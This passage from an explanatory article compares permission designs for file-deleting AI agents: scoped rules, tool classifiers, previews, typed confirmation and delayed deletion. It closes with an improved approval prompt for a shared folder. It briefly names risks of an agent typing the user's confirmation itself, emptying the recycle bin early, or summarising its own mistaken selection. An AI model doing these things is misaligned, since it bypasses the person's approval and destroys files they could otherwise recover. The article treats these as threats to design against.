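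Brigham and colleagues found that no design was best in every setting. They also found that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, that AI help can reduce the mental effort of deciding, and that designers have to allow for approval fatigue. Because the users were simulated, these results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how much effort real people would save or how soon they would tire.

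Permission rules based on commands are especially poorly suited to later cases. The YoloFS paper reports that Codex's "don't ask again" option tended to cover either too much or only one long command that would never come up again. A YoloFS rule applies to a file or folder, whichever command the agent uses. But a rule that lets the agent add files to a shared folder also lets it delete files there, so the user still depends on staging.

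A rule against deletion works only if the harness recognizes a deletion. Yan built a classifier that labels what a tool can do based on its description. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its main label matched people's in 90 percent of cases. The test deliberately included difficult tools, but a mislabeled deletion tool could still bypass the user's rule. The classifier also doesn't identify which files a particular call would affect.

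For sharing personal data, Wu and colleagues propose predicting the user's answers and asking only when a prediction isn't confident. They also want users to be able to withdraw a permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw a permission, but few of the proposed systems do. Withdrawing a permission stops only future actions, so it won't bring back files the agent has already deleted under an overly broad rule.

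Yan's participants mostly avoided the problem by writing rules that told the assistant to ask. That leaves the decision to the prompt.

### Previews, typed confirmation and delayed deletion

Of the three common safeguards in such prompts, previews have the most supporting evidence, mainly from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But the plan experiment shows that a preview of what an agent intends to do can look convincing and still be wrong. A preview of what a command actually did, as in YoloFS, avoids that problem.

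Advice on what a preview should contain comes mostly from designers' practice. Cloudscape Design System recommends a direct link to each affected item where possible, and a button that names the action, such as "Delete" rather than "OK". It also says that if the user refuses, the assistant should explain how to make the change by hand. After acting, the assistant should list what changed and, where possible, offer a "Revert changes" option. These suggestions are reasonable, but Cloudscape reports no test of them.

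Typed confirmation requires the user to type something, usually the name of the item, before the delete button works. Many services for programmers use it when someone deletes a whole project. Cloudscape doesn't specify the form of its additional confirmation, and neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested typing. Typing the name probably interrupts a habit of clicking "yes". It could catch a deletion aimed at the wrong folder, but not one aimed at the wrong file in the right folder, because typing "Team Shared" confirms only the folder's name. If every deletion required typed confirmation, people would soon type the name by habit too.

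An agent that controls the screen could type the name itself, so the harness has to make sure the confirmation comes from the person. YoloFS similarly accepts permission decisions only from the user.

The argument for delaying deletion is based on the theory of option value and on accidents such as the one at PocketOS, not on experiments. A delay is useful only if it lasts until someone is likely to notice the files are gone. A 48-hour delay like Railway's that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work. The agent also must not be able to end the delay early by emptying the bin.

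### A better prompt for the shared folder

Salerno and colleagues conclude from their study of practitioners that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A typical approval prompt for the shared folder answers none of these questions:

> Run this command?
>
> find "/Team Shared" -type f -mtime +730 -delete
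>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again for "find" / No

The command permanently deletes every file that nobody has changed for about two years, including files that people open every week but never edit, such as a signed contract. The prompt doesn't show how many files would be deleted or who owns them. The second answer would allow similar deletions in any folder.

In a better version, the agent proposes a safer action and the prompt describes its effects:

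> Move 214 files from Team Shared to the recycle bin?
>
> You asked: "Clear the old files out of our shared folder."
>
> How the agent chose them: nobody has changed these files since December 5, 2024.
>
> Owners: you (171 files), Maria (31), Tom (12).
>
> Check first: people opened 6 of these files in the past month, including 2 signed contracts.
>
> Recovery: you or the owner can restore any of the 214 files until January 4, 2027. After that, they are gone for good.
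>
> Move only my 171 files / Move all 214 files / See the full list / Cancel

The request and the agent's interpretation of "old" appear together, so the user can compare them. The line about recently opened files points to the most likely mistakes, which few people would find by scrolling through 214 names. The first button lets the user go ahead without deciding for Maria and Tom.

The harness should take the counts, owners and dates from the file system, because the agent's summary could repeat its mistake. It should also check the recovery date with the service that stores the files, since a recycle bin may not cover deletions made by a program. If it can't confirm the date, it should note that in the prompt. Emptying the bin before January 4 would need a separate prompt, because nobody could restore the files once the bin was emptied.
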